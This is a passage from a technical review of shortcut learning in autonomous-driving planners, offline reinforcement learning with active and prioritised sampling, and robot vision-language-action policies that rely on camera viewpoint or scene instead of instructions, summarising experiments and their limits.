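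Rare situations don't necessarily require a planner to use its cameras, and the way WOD-E2E is labelled adds to this concern. Raters look for the earliest moment at which the problem is visible, but Xu and colleagues tell them to choose a frame in which the car has already started to respond. The planner also receives the car's past path, speed and acceleration. If the car has begun to brake for a flock of birds, part of the answer can be inferred from the deceleration alone. Löwens and colleagues found the same kind of hint in NAVSIM. Testing a network that receives only the motion history would show how much this hint affects scores on WOD-E2E.

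### Simple turns in closed loop

If open-loop tests need only a better mix of driving situations, a planner that does well on a test made up entirely of turns should be able to turn. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LaWanle* with 269 turns in three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recorded drives.

Under a strict rule, four leading planners with NAVSIM scores produced a successful plan in 86 to 95 per cent of NAVSIM's turns. When they drove the simulated turns themselves, they passed 9 to 68 per cent, depending on the planner and the simulator, even though the rule was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88 to 100 per cent. The planners failed most often by leaving the road or hitting something beside it. Collisions with other vehicles accounted for only about a tenth of the failures.

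Reliance on the vehicle state doesn't explain most of this. When Gao and colleagues started one planner from positions a human driver had reached, its plan strayed more than a metre from the human path in only 2 to 3 per cent of frames inside a junction. When the planner continued from its own positions, that rose to 12 per cent. It could plan the turn but could not recover from its own small errors. Rotating the car by four degrees at the entrance to a junction made three planners fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Correcting the heading of their plans, usually by less than two degrees, fixed about half of the failed turns.

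Some failures might still involve the cue. In one simulator, the most common failure for two of the planners was not taking the turn at all, which is what a car that continued its current motion would do. Gao and colleagues did not test whether the cue explained these failures.

More recordings of good human turns would help little with the failures caused by drift, because human drivers rarely enter a junction at a bad angle. Gao and colleagues took an open-source lane-keeping model that passed 19 per cent of the turns in one simulator and trained 5 per cent of its parameters. Training on recordings raised the pass rate to 51 per cent, and DAgger, which labels the situations the model reaches by itself, raised it to 76 per cent. In the two simulators where they did no training, the pass rate rose from 11 to 56 per cent and from 3 to 47 per cent. Further training on deliberately disturbed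 turns taught the model to correct those disturbances, but it did not improve the turns the model drove by itself any more than equally long training on the old data did.

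## Offline agents that follow a brake light instead of the traffic light

The planners in the last section learned from the path a human driver took. An offline reinforcement learning agent also learns from recorded rewards, but these often can't correct a shortcut, because each reward belongs to an action the recorded driver took. If the driver never ran a red light, the data contain no penalty for running one, and a rule based on brake lights looks nearly as good as one based on the traffic light.

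Gupta and colleagues tested whether such agents learn this kind of shortcut. They also tested a remedy that changes only how often the agent sees each stored example, leaving the dataset and the learning objective unchanged.

### Q-values and a penalty that resembles imitation

Their agents learn Q-values. Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Every recorded transition offers a check on this estimate, because the value of an action should equal the reward that followed plus the value of the best action in the next state. The gap between the two is the temporal-difference error:

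δ = r + γ · max over a′ of Q̄(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount on later rewards. Q̄ is an older copy of the network that changes only at intervals, which keeps the target fixed between updates. Suppose the network's estimate for an action is 5, the reward is 0, the best next action has a value of 8 and γ is 0.9. The target is 7.2 and the error is 2.2, so training raises the estimate.

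The maximum causes trouble when the data are fixed. In any given state, the recordings lack some actions, and the network can only guess their values. The maximum picks out the highest guess, and training then passes it back to earlier states. An online agent would try the overvalued action and find out, but an offline agent can't. Gupta and colleagues therefore used Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), an algorithm from 2020 that adds a penalty to the usual squared error. It minimises

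½ · E[ δ² ] + α₀ · E[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data) ]

where E is an average over sampled transitions, a_data is the recorded action and α₀ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty raises the value of the recorded action relative to the others.

The second bracket equals −log( exp Q(s, a_data) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a) ), the standard loss for a classifier that predicts the recorded action and uses the Q-values as its scores. CQL therefore contains a form of behavioural cloning. Relying on a cue that predicts what the driver did lowers this term just as it lowers an imitation loss, and gradient descent should again learn strong cues earlier than weak ones.

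### Four junctions with equal weight

Gupta and colleagues trained an agent by ordinary reinforcement learning and used it to collect 7,000 episodes in the junction grid world, which they call Traffic-World. They made the light less likely to turn red as the car approached it. The light stays green throughout most episodes. In some, the car waits at a red light behind another vehicle, and in only a couple, the car is first in the queue at a red light.

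The test has four scenarios. The last column shows what a car would do if it responded only to the flashing tile that mimics brake lights.

| Scenario | Rare in training? | Right behaviour | Rule based on the tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road, green light, tile lit | yes | go | stops |
| Clear road, red light, tile unlit | yes | stop | goes |
| Starts in traffic, light turns red as the car reaches it | yes | wait, then go | depends on the vehicle ahead |
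| Traffic, green light throughout | no | follow the traffic | works |

Because all four scenarios count equally in the average reward, three quarters of the score depends on the three rare ones. The first two scenarios also reveal different errors. In one, the car stops for no reason, and in the other, it runs a red light.

With the tile in the images, an agent trained with uniform sampling needed four times as many gradient steps to reach the solution that another agent found without the tile. This control helps separate the two meanings of a long tail. Red lights at the front of the queue are rare with or without the tile, so a shortage of examples alone would have slowed both agents, and the delay must come largely from the tile. The agent trained with the tile eventually solved the task, so the dataset contained enough decisive examples to learn from.

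### Choosing examples by disagreement

Active sampling means choosing training examples by a score that the model itself supplies. Gupta and colleagues' main version works as follows:

1. Train several Q-networks on the same transitions, each with its own targets. Sample uniformly for the first pass through the data, because the uncertainty of an untrained network can be very inaccurate. The ensemble had three networks in Traffic-World and five in the other main experiments.
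2. For each stored transition, let every network compute the advantage of an action, which is its Q-value minus a weighted average of the Q-values of all actions in that state. The weights are proportional to exp Q(s, a).
3. Take the variance of this advantage across the networks as the transition's score.
4. Divide each score by the sum of all scores, and use the result as the probability of drawing that transition for the next batch.
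5. Recompute all the scores every few gradient steps (four in Traffic-World, eight elsewhere).

The method uses advantages because two networks can give the same action the highest value even if one network's values are all ten points higher. Subtracting the average removes that offset. For the action in step 2, Gupta and colleagues tried both the recorded action and the one the network rates highest.

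A simple calculation shows how far this changes the mix. If 2 per cent of transitions are decisive and their scores are k times as high as the rest, their share of a batch is

0.02k / (0.02k + 0.98)

The share is about 17 per cent with k = 10 and half with k = 49. Nobody has to label the decisive transitions or know what the cue is. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, weighted driving frames using a model whose only input was the cue.

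The method works only if decisive transitions get high scores. Gupta and colleagues checked this for one rare case, in which the tile is lit but the recorded car moves forward because it still has space ahead. After one pass of uniform training, these transitions were in the 98th percentile of scores.

The other scoring method uses the size of the temporal-difference error instead of the variance. This is the idea behind prioritised experience replay, a common technique in online reinforcement learning, where the agent stores its own past transitions and revisits those with large errors more often. In Traffic-World, all active versions with the tile did about as well as uniform sampling without the tile, but results with the temporal-difference error varied more between runs. Some runs reached a good solution very early, but the average across runs stayed below the maximum.

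Resampling the same transition many times also sometimes made the Q-values of neighbouring steps in the episode explode. This happened only in the two environments with short episodes and rare rewards, and only when the score came from the temporal-difference error or from the variance for the recorded action. Limiting the size of gradients partly helped. Scoring whole episodes instead of single transitions made training much steadier.

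### A maze that seems solved too early

In the second environment, Maze, the agent starts at the bottom left and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal. The dataset has 6,000 episodes with the goal at the top right and 200 with the goal in a random place, so the top-right corner is a cue for the goal. An appendix to the paper swaps these numbers, but the main text is probably correct, because the corner would hardly be a cue if most goals were random. The design follows earlier experiments in which online agents kept going to the corner after the goal had moved.

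In Maze, uniform and active sampling did equally well when the goal was in the corner. When the goal was elsewhere, active sampling matched the best reward of uniform sampling in half the training steps, but both then levelled off at a similar reward. Agents that scored poorly under uniform sampling could still reach the corner of hard mazes, which suggests that they had learned to navigate and failed only because they pursued the wrong goal.

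Speed matters because engineers often stop training when a test score stops improving. In Maze, reward with the goal in the corner levelled off between 10,000 and 20,000 gradient steps. Gupta and colleagues point out that the average reward on a test set with the same mix as the training data would have levelled off there too. Random goals make up 200 of the 6,200 episodes, or 3.2 per cent. If the average reward on those episodes rose from 5 to 8, the average on such a test set would rise by only about 0.1 on a scale of 10. An engineer could easily miss that increase and stop training before the confusion was resolved.

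Under uniform sampling, then, training looks finished by the natural test before it reaches the steps that would correct the agent's mistake. Gupta and colleagues expect that an actively trained agent stopped at the same point would do much better than the uniformly trained one on random goals and about as well on the others.

Training for longer as a precaution isn't safe either. Reward in offline reinforcement learning often falls again late in training, as the network fits the CQL penalty too closely. Gupta and colleagues therefore measured reward after every pass through the data and counted one method as better than another only if its lead lasted for at least two evaluations in a row.

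That procedure requires an environment in which the agent can act. In Traffic-World and Maze, it also requires test scenarios that separate the cue from the relevant feature. The sampling method can be used without knowing the cue, but someone who knew it had to design the tests that determine when to stop. An engineer who had only recordings and didn't know the cue would have neither the environment nor the tests.

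### Enduro and the other Atari games

For a less artificial test, Gupta and colleagues used existing recordings of Atari games and displayed the previous action on the screen, as de Haan and colleagues had done with behavioural cloning. They used uniform sampling to train CQL agents on 20 games, with and without the display. The confusion appeared in only a few games. They chose Enduro, a racing game that rewards overtaking, because the display consistently slowed learning there and lowered the final reward.

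The Enduro result therefore shows what active sampling can do when the confusion exists, but it gives little evidence of how common the confusion is. Most of the 20 games had no such confusion to fix.

With the previous action on the screen, active sampling earned about 40 per cent more reward than uniform sampling. Scoring transitions by variance or by temporal-difference error led to similar rewards, but the temporal-difference error took twice as long to compute. To save compute, another version updated the scores only for transitions in the latest batch. It reached nearly the same reward but needed twice as many gradient steps, because many stored scores were out of date.

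Hyperparameters don't explain the difference, since Gupta and colleagues tuned them for uniform sampling and reused them for active sampling. But they reported uniform sampling on screens with and without the displayed action, and active sampling only on screens with it. Some of the 40 per cent may therefore come from a general benefit of revisiting uncertain transitions and have little to do with the cue.

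Gupta and colleagues also trained on random subsets of the Enduro data. Active sampling on 70 per cent of the data beat uniform sampling on all of it. Across the dataset sizes they tested, uniform sampling scored between 470 and 660, while sampling by variance for the recorded action scored between 780 and 1,000. They suggest that collecting more data with the same skew is unlikely to resolve the confusion. The results support the weaker claim that more data helps less than better use of the existing data, because the reward under uniform sampling also rose with the amount of data.

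Another experiment tested whether better scores lead to faster learning. Gupta and colleagues trained an ensemble of three networks and one of ten on identical transitions, using only one ensemble's scores to choose them. The smaller ensemble learned faster when the scores came from the larger one, though it still ended at a lower reward than the larger one. The larger ensemble learned more slowly when the scores came from the smaller one. Only the choice of data changed, so the difference in speed must come from the scores. This difference shrank when both ensembles began with a longer period of uniform sampling, probably because even three networks give useful scores once they have trained for a while.

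### High scores for chance outcomes

A transition can have a large temporal-difference error either because it exposes a shortcut or because its outcome was due to chance. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and leave tests with noisy rewards and transitions to future work.

Suppose an action has a random reward with mean μ and variance σ², and ends the episode. If the current estimate is Q, the average squared error is

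(μ − Q)² + σ²

Training can reduce the first term to zero but can't change the second. A noisy transition therefore keeps its high score even after the agent has learned all it can from it.

Repeated sampling of lucky outcomes can also make the estimate wrong. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026), in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, use a task with two actions. The safe action always pays 2. The risky one pays 100 with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 1 on average. Imagine that an agent samples transitions in proportion to their absolute error and makes no correction for this. At an estimate of Q, a win has an error of 100 − Q and a loss has an error of Q. Training settles where Q equals the average reward in the sampled batches, which gives

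( Q / (100 − Q) )² = 0.01 / 0.99

The solution is about 9.1. The agent values the risky action at nine times its true worth and prefers it to the safe one.

Prioritised replay usually includes a correction that gives oversampled transitions less weight in the loss. With a partial correction that grew during training, Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof's agents learned to choose the safe action, but more slowly than under uniform sampling. A full correction is a drawback when trying to prevent shortcuts, because it restores the average that uniform sampling would give, including the original skew. That may be why Gupta and colleagues got better results with the correction switched off.

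The harm was larger in FrozenLake, a grid of slippery ice where a move sometimes takes the agent in the wrong direction and the agent loses 300 points if it falls into a hole. Late in training, agents succeeded in 86.3 per cent of episodes with uniform sampling and 61.7 per cent with prioritised sampling. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof's remedy uses the priorities only to choose a state and action, then samples uniformly from the recorded outcomes of that pair. It raised the success rate to 87.1 per cent.

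The same idea would suit the junction. A red light with no car ahead is a different state from a red light behind a stationary car, so the first could keep its extra weight without lucky outcomes gaining any. But with camera images, two states are rarely identical, so a program has to group similar ones. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof used a separate network to do this in five simple video games, and it reduced the damage from noisy rewards in four of them. If the grouping didn't take a small traffic light into account, it would merge the states that need to stay separate.

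Disagreement between networks is less vulnerable to noise, at least in principle. Given enough data, all the networks should converge on the same average, however much individual outcomes vary. But Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, argue that disagreement alone is a poor guide. Their score is

½ · log( 1 + E / A )

where A is the estimated noise in the outcomes. E adds the disagreement between the networks to the squared distance between their average estimate and the target. Dividing by A favours transitions from which the agent can learn quickly, since one observation of a noisy outcome says little about its mean. Including the distance from the target covers cases in which the networks agree on a wrong value.

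A shortcut could easily produce such agreement. If every network in the ensemble relies on the tile, all of them will misjudge a red light with no car ahead in the same way, so the variance will be low and active sampling will skip the transitions that matter. In the rare case that Gupta and colleagues checked, the networks still disagreed after one pass through the data, but a stronger cue or a less varied ensemble might produce a different result.

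Prioritising by Carrasco-Davis and colleagues' score gave a higher median result than prioritising by temporal-difference error on 57 Atari games, with three runs per game. Results for prioritised sampling are mixed overall. In *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) tested several variants, including one designed to avoid prioritising noise. None consistently beat uniform sampling on control tasks. These studies all concern online agents, which can correct an overestimate of an action's value by trying the action again.

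### Prioritised sampling from a fixed dataset

Offline results vary partly because researchers use "imbalanced" to mean different things. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) use it for data that cover some regions of the environment far more densely than others. They tested CQL on a simulated four-legged robot walking through a maze, using data with few recordings near the goal. Performance fell as the imbalance grew. Sampling by temporal-difference error lowered performance further, even at the mildest level of imbalance.

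They suggest that the resampling itself is responsible. As the errors change during training, so does the mix of transitions drawn, and the behaviour in that mix drifts away from the behaviour that produced the data. This extra mismatch causes further errors in the Q-values. Their results don't necessarily conflict with Traffic-World, where sampling by the same error helped. The junction data contained enough decisive examples, and the agent had to stop relying on a tile. In the robot's maze, the data covered the rare states poorly, and sampling the same few transitions more often adds no information about the states around them.

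Jiang and colleagues also show that a single penalty strength can fail on such data. In a grid of four rooms, the recordings from the first room are plentiful but contain many poor actions, while those from the last room are few but nearly optimal. A weak penalty let the agent depart from the poor actions and leave the first room, but it then failed in the last one. A strong penalty had the opposite effect. Their method keeps CQL and adds a search for similar past experiences that the agent can use in states with little data.

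In *Decoupled Prioritized Resampling for Offline RL*, Yue, Kang and colleagues (2023) found a way to resample offline data without destabilising the value estimates. They draw good actions more often when training the policy but sample uniformly when learning the values, which they describe as crucial for stability. This improved all five algorithms they tried, including CQL. Gupta and colleagues applied active sampling to the whole CQL objective, which may have contributed to the exploding Q-values. They did not test the alternative of sampling uniformly for the squared error and actively for the penalty.

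However, Yue and colleagues looked for good actions rather than decisive examples. Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023) did the same in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, using imbalanced datasets with a few high-reward episodes among many low-reward ones. They reweight the data to resemble the behaviour of a better policy, and report large gains on 72 such datasets. In the junction data, a good driver acts correctly in both aligned and decisive examples, so the quality of an action doesn't distinguish them. An episode with a long wait at a red light might even earn less reward than one with a green light throughout, in which case giving more weight to high-reward episodes would make the decisive examples rarer.

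*Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) studies a setting that Gupta and colleagues left for future work, in which an agent starts with recordings and then keeps learning by acting. Its method samples stored transitions more often when their actions look advantageous and they resemble what the agent now encounters. If the agent's own driving brings it to the front of the queue more often, recordings of that situation should be sampled more often too.

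### Real driving logs

*Mining the Long Tail* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) is the closest test of active sampling on realistic data. Guillen-Perez trained CQL agents on more than 100,000 recorded traffic scenarios from Waymo and tested them in a simulator built on the same kind of data. One of the sampling methods resembles Gupta and colleagues' approach. Five policies first learn to imitate the drivers, each from a different 80 per cent of the data, and moments when they disagree about acceleration and turning are more likely to be sampled. Unlike Gupta and colleagues, Guillen-Perez computes the disagreement scores only once, before training the CQL agent.

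| Sampling of recorded moments | Collisions | Leaves the road | Runs a red light | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 16.0% | 29.5% | 15.0% | 63.5% |
| Uniform, with an added imitation loss | 14.0% | 24.0% | 13.5% | 64.5% |
| Hand-written danger scores | 8.0% | 20.5% | 3.5% | 74.5% |
| Rare driver actions | 6.5% | 16.5% | 4.0% | 79.5% |
| Disagreement between five policies | 5.5% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 81.0% |

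Guillen-Perez compares the last row with the first, but the second row is probably the fairer baseline, because every agent is described as starting training with an imitation loss. The improvement over the second row is still large. Differences between the three active methods are harder to interpret. The paper reports a test of 1,000 scenarios, yet every percentage in the table is a multiple of 0.5, as it would be with 200 scenarios. In a test of that size, the gap between 5.5 and 6.5 per cent would be two collisions.

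Sampling by rare actions worked well for Guillen-Perez, although weighting by action frequency had made Wen and colleagues' policies drive worse. Guillen-Perez sorted actions into a fine grid, which can separate an emergency stop from ordinary slowing, while Wen and colleagues used six broad groups. Guillen-Perez's agents also learned from rewards and didn't receive a history of images. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered.

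Each agent received the state of the traffic light as a direct input, so missing information does not explain why the uniformly trained agents ran red lights. They may have relied on the movement of other vehicles, as in the junction example, or they may have had too few training updates on moments when the light mattered. Li and colleagues changed the speed reading on its own to test its effect, but Guillen-Perez did not change inputs one at a time, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

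*Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) concerns the second explanation. It proves that ordinary training on uneven demonstrations makes a robot focus too much on the behaviours it sees most often, and it proposes a method that automatically learns how to weight the data in a fixed dataset. This reweighting can help with a neglected part of a task even if no cue is involved.

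*CUPID* (2025) tests reweighting against a known cue more clearly, though with imitation learning. A robot arm had to take a book from a shelf in one of two ways. The demonstrations showed both ways equally often, but each was usually paired with one background colour. When the background was white, the robot often pulled the book out horizontally even if another book was lying on top, making the other book fall. It succeeded in 44 per cent of attempts.

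*CUPID* estimates how each demonstration affects the robot's success and changes the dataset accordingly. It identified horizontal pulls against a white background, and the success rate rose to 84 per cent. A competing method, which trained a classifier to tell failed attempts from successful ones, appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book instead. The book was present when the robot failed, but the white background had led the robot to choose the wrong movement.

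## Robot arms that follow the camera viewpoint instead of the instruction

In the bookshelf test in *CUPID*, a robot used the background colour to choose between two movements. Robots can also learn to rely on the background from large pooled datasets, because each laboratory contributes recordings of a few tasks in a few rooms.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recorded episodes from many laboratories and kinds of robot. When instructed to "put the spoon on the towel" in a simulator called SIMPLER, all three consistently picked up a coke can instead. The spoon task comes from a part of the collection called Bridge, and the coke-can task occurs only in another part, called RT-1, so the failure isn't explained by a task missing from the training data. The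 policies apparently ignored the instruction and did the task that went with the scene.

These policies take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. Researchers call such a policy a vision-language-action model when it builds on a network pretrained on images and text. The instruction and the position of the object it names are the relevant features, and the camera viewpoint and background are cues.

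### Tasks that never share a scene

Most of the collection's sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks, so a minority must supply nearly all of the 182,158 different tasks. Only 165 tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset. The scenes hardly overlap either. Xing and colleagues compared the opening images of the episodes and found that they formed separate clusters, whereas collections of ordinary photographs blend into one another. Even DROID, a newer robot dataset that aims for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse than the photograph collections. The researchers call this combination of narrow, separate sub-datasets fragmentation.

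If every recording in one kitchen shows a coke can being lifted and every recording in another shows a spoon being moved, the task can be identified from the kitchen alone and the instruction adds no information. A decisive example would swap the pairing, such as by showing the spoon task in the coke-can kitchen. Reweighting could help with the junction recordings, where about 2 per cent were decisive, but here there are almost no decisive examples to upweight.

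Fragmentation can also occur within a sub-dataset. In one recorded at Berkeley, people moving around the laboratory changed the background over time, and these changes happened to coincide with changes of task. In another, Language Table, the lighting changed occasionally, but this was harmless because the changes were unrelated to the task.

### One bit of shared information

Xing and colleagues measured the link between scene and task with normalised mutual information. Let u be the task, here an object's position and the matching instruction, and let v be the viewpoint. The entropy H is the uncertainty about a factor in bits, so four equally likely viewpoints have an entropy of 2. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. The normalised version is

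Ī = 2·I(u, v) / ( H(u) + H(v) )

which is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

The derivation assumes two sub-datasets that each supply half of the data and have no viewpoint or position in common. Within each one, viewpoint and position are independent. Specifying a position in the pooled data then takes one bit for the sub-dataset, plus the average uncertainty inside it, and the same holds for viewpoints:

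H(u) = 1 + ½·( H(u₁) + H(u₂) )

H(v) = 1 + ½·( H(v₁) + H(v₂) )

A viewpoint reveals which sub-dataset a recording comes from, which is one bit. It reveals nothing more about the position, because the two are independent within the sub-dataset. So I(u, v) = 1. If C is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets,

Ī = 2 / ( 2 + C/2 ) = 4 / ( C + 4 )

If each sub-dataset has one viewpoint and one position, C is 0 and the result is 1. If each has four equally likely viewpoints and four equally likely positions, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the result is 4/12, or one third.

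The shared information is one bit in both cases. Diversity lowers the normalised figure only by adding uncertainty that the viewpoint doesn't resolve. This may still help, because a policy that makes one fixed movement per viewpoint would now be right in only a quarter of the recordings, so training has to use the position or the instruction. However, a policy that used the viewpoint to narrow eight positions to four, and the instruction to choose among those four, would fit all the data and could still fail on a new pairing. The formula can't predict whether a network will learn this rule or the correct one, so experiments are needed.

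Sharing viewpoints or positions between the sub-datasets weakens the link. For this case, Xing and colleagues give an upper bound of (4 − K)/(C + 4 − K), where K ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 4 (complete overlap). Their proof holds only if both sub-datasets contain each shared value equally often.

They also suspect that the distance between sub-datasets matters. In a linear model, a factor that varies over a wider range produces a larger gradient, as the cue did in the two-feature model of the bird photographs. Instructions in Open X-Embodiment are fairly similar across sub-datasets, but the images differ greatly, so a model would tend to learn from the images first.

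### Swapped viewpoints in simulation

To test these ideas, Xing and colleagues used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for a robot arm. In each of the ten tasks they chose, the arm must put a bowl on a red plate. The bowl's starting place, such as a drawer or a shelf, differs between tasks and is named in the instruction. They built two sub-datasets, each with its own range of camera angles and its own starting positions, and trained policies on both together. They then tested the policies on each set of positions, seen from the other set's camera angles.

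A person watched a video of every attempt and scored it 1 if the policy clearly did the task associated with the viewpoint, 0.5 if its behaviour was unclear, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, successfully or not. The shortcut score is the average of these scores.

Widening the range of angles within each sub-dataset reduced reliance on the viewpoint, as did moving the two ranges closer together. This held for Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction; MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model; and π0, a larger one already pretrained on robot data. All three went from zero success on unseen pairings to some success. The shortcut score fell before success began to rise, so a policy could stop following the viewpoint before it learned the right movement. Varying the bowl's position more helped the two models that received instructions but not Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues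 suggest that without language it could not identify which feature of the image mattered.

The camera angles were deliberately chosen near the point where each policy's behaviour changed, so the experiments show the direction of the effect but are weak evidence of its usual size.

More variety can also make a policy worse. Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own viewpoint. MiniVLA's success on unseen pairings dropped to zero, although the test positions and viewpoints stayed the same. If each of the two original viewpoints covered five equally common tasks, the normalised mutual information between viewpoint and task rose from about 0.46 to 1. The extra viewpoints broke the independence within each sub-dataset and split the data into ten isolated pieces.

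### A third object filmed from both sides

In a real-robot test, Xing and colleagues set up two cameras and kept both a tissue bag and a snack bag on the table throughout. They recorded 20 demonstrations of moving the tissue bag, all from the left camera, and 20 of moving the snack bag, all from the right. After they fine-tuned π0 on data of this kind, it often picked up the bag that the demonstrations had paired with the camera in use, even when they asked for the other one.

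They then tried two remedies. One added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. The other used ZeroNVS, an image-generating network, to recreate every training image from the other camera's viewpoint.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success on unseen pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
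| With synthetic images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Adding a third object is the more interesting remedy because it doesn't supply the missing pairings, so the robot still had no recording of the snack bag task from the left camera. But the rule "left camera, so take the tissue bag" is now wrong whenever the instruction names the third object, so these recordings distinguish following the instruction from following the viewpoint. The policy learned from them about following instructions, and this carried over to the other two objects.

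The formula helps separate the effects of variety and overlap. If the third object makes up half of each sub-dataset, the normalised mutual information falls from 1 to 0.4. If the engineer had instead added a different new object for each viewpoint, each sub-dataset would be just as varied, but the normalised mutual information would fall only to about 0.67.

The ranking of the two remedies is uncertain because there were few trials. With ten for each of the two unseen pairings, success rates of 0.75 and 0.55 would be 15 and 11 successes out of 20. The improvement over the baseline's 4 out of 20 is much clearer. The experiment did not include a control with an equal number of extra recordings of the original pairings, though the theory predicts that these would not help.

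Xing and colleagues also tried swapping objects between images. One sub-dataset showed a banana from the left camera on a yellow tablecloth, and the other showed a watermelon from the right camera with no cloth. A program cut out each object, filled in the background, pasted the other object in its place and added the original elsewhere as a distraction. This lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot and from 1.0 to 0.68 in SIMPLER. They focused on the shortcut score because the edited images were too crude for a fair test of success. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the use of generated images in robot training as a problem of data composition in its own right.

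The experiments only partly explain the original coke-can failure. Xing and colleagues did not identify the specific features the three policies relied on, and they did not test augmentation on a dataset as large as the full Open X-Embodiment collection. They acknowledge that their real-world tests were small. The shortcut score also depends on human judgement. They did not study changes to the model or the training objective, which became the focus of several papers in 2026.

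### Training with the instructions removed

If the scene identifies the task, a policy should do well without any instruction. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a vision-language-action model on all four parts of LIBERO with the instructions hidden. The table gives success rates.

| Part of LIBERO | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
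| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three parts, each scene is paired with one task. In Goal, ten tasks share one scene, and 9.8 per cent is about what a policy would get by guessing among them.

*APT* (2026) gives a bound that explains the pattern. Let ε be the remaining uncertainty about the instruction once the policy has seen the image. The lowest losses achievable with and without instructions then satisfy

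L(with) ≤ L(without) ≤ L(with) + ε

When the scene determines the task, ε is close to zero and the instruction adds almost nothing to training. With ten equally likely tasks in one scene, ε is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the instruction can contribute much more.

These results show that a policy can succeed on most of LIBERO without instructions, but a policy trained with instructions may still use them. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instructions only at test time. Average success fell from 97.1 to 69.1 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9 to 51.7 for π0.5 and from 94.2 to 18.5 for π0. The three models scored similarly with instructions but depended on them to very different degrees.

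Fang and colleagues then built LIBERO-CF, which pairs familiar scenes with instructions for a different, feasible task. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 4.7 per cent of attempts and the object from the scene's original task in 83.6 per cent. For π0.5 the figures were 30.8 and 65.6 per cent. When the researchers removed the original object from one set of tasks and kept the new instruction, average success across the three models doubled from 20 to 40 per cent, so inability to do the new task explained only part of the failure. Grant, Zhao and Wang examined the internal workings of three robot policies in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* and also found that vision dominated.

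### When the instruction becomes the cue

Other studies found policies that respond to the instruction but use it in the wrong way. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models on new combinations of colour and position, with two objects to choose from. One model, GR00T-N1.6, was right on 100 per cent of instructions that named a position but 5 per cent of those that named a colour. A model that ignored the instruction would be right about half the time, so the 5 per cent score suggests that the word "red" triggered a particular movement, such as reaching down, wherever the red object was.

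In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe a similar failure in π0.5. They changed the instruction or the scene in 381 trials and classified what the robot did. It followed a behaviour from training in 69 per cent of trials and did what the change required, or nearly did, in 27 per cent. Some of these trained behaviours belonged to a different task, which would be unlikely if the policy had ignored the instruction.

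The arm still used its camera. In nine trials, Chen and colleagues swapped two objects and shifted them slightly. Each time, the arm adjusted to the shift and reached accurately for the wrong object, which was now where the requested one had been. The instruction had selected a familiar movement, and the camera guided only its final stage. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) likewise suggests that language may serve mainly to identify a task, which would explain why the models it tested responded poorly to instructions about how to carry one out.

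Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, compared six models and found both kinds of shortcut. When the scene stayed the same but the instruction named a different object, OpenVLA-OFT and two other models followed the scene and moved to the location for its original task. Three models of the π family followed the object's name and mostly moved to where that object had been during training. The name worked as a cue because, in the training data, each name was paired with a location as reliably as each scene was paired with a task.

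One way to break the second link is to record the same instruction in scenes that require different movements. When Chen and colleagues did this with a real robot arm, using 400 demonstrations for each policy, success at unseen positions rose from 3 in 40 attempts to 35 in 40. The images must also make clear which movement is right. In an early version in LIBERO, they mirrored scenes front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94 to 24 per cent. Mirroring left to right, or adding a shift, made the scenes look different enough to fix this.

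### Remedies that leave the data unchanged

New recordings are expensive, so several of these papers try to get more out of existing data. Chen and colleagues searched the recordings of CALVIN, another robot benchmark, for pairs in which the same instruction called for different movements, and trained on both members of each pair in the same update. The robot then completed five tasks 76 per cent of the time, up from 58 per cent, without new demonstrations. The method depends on the data already containing such pairs.

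Lian and colleagues changed the training objective. Besides predicting the action a, their model learns to raise

log [ π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v) ] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

where v is the image and ℓ the instruction. The left side is large when the instruction makes an action much more likely than the image alone does. To estimate both parts, they run the model twice during training, once with the instruction hidden from the part that produces the action. Average success on four tasks in SIMPLER rose from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent. A change to the network that the method requires accounted for about two points of this.

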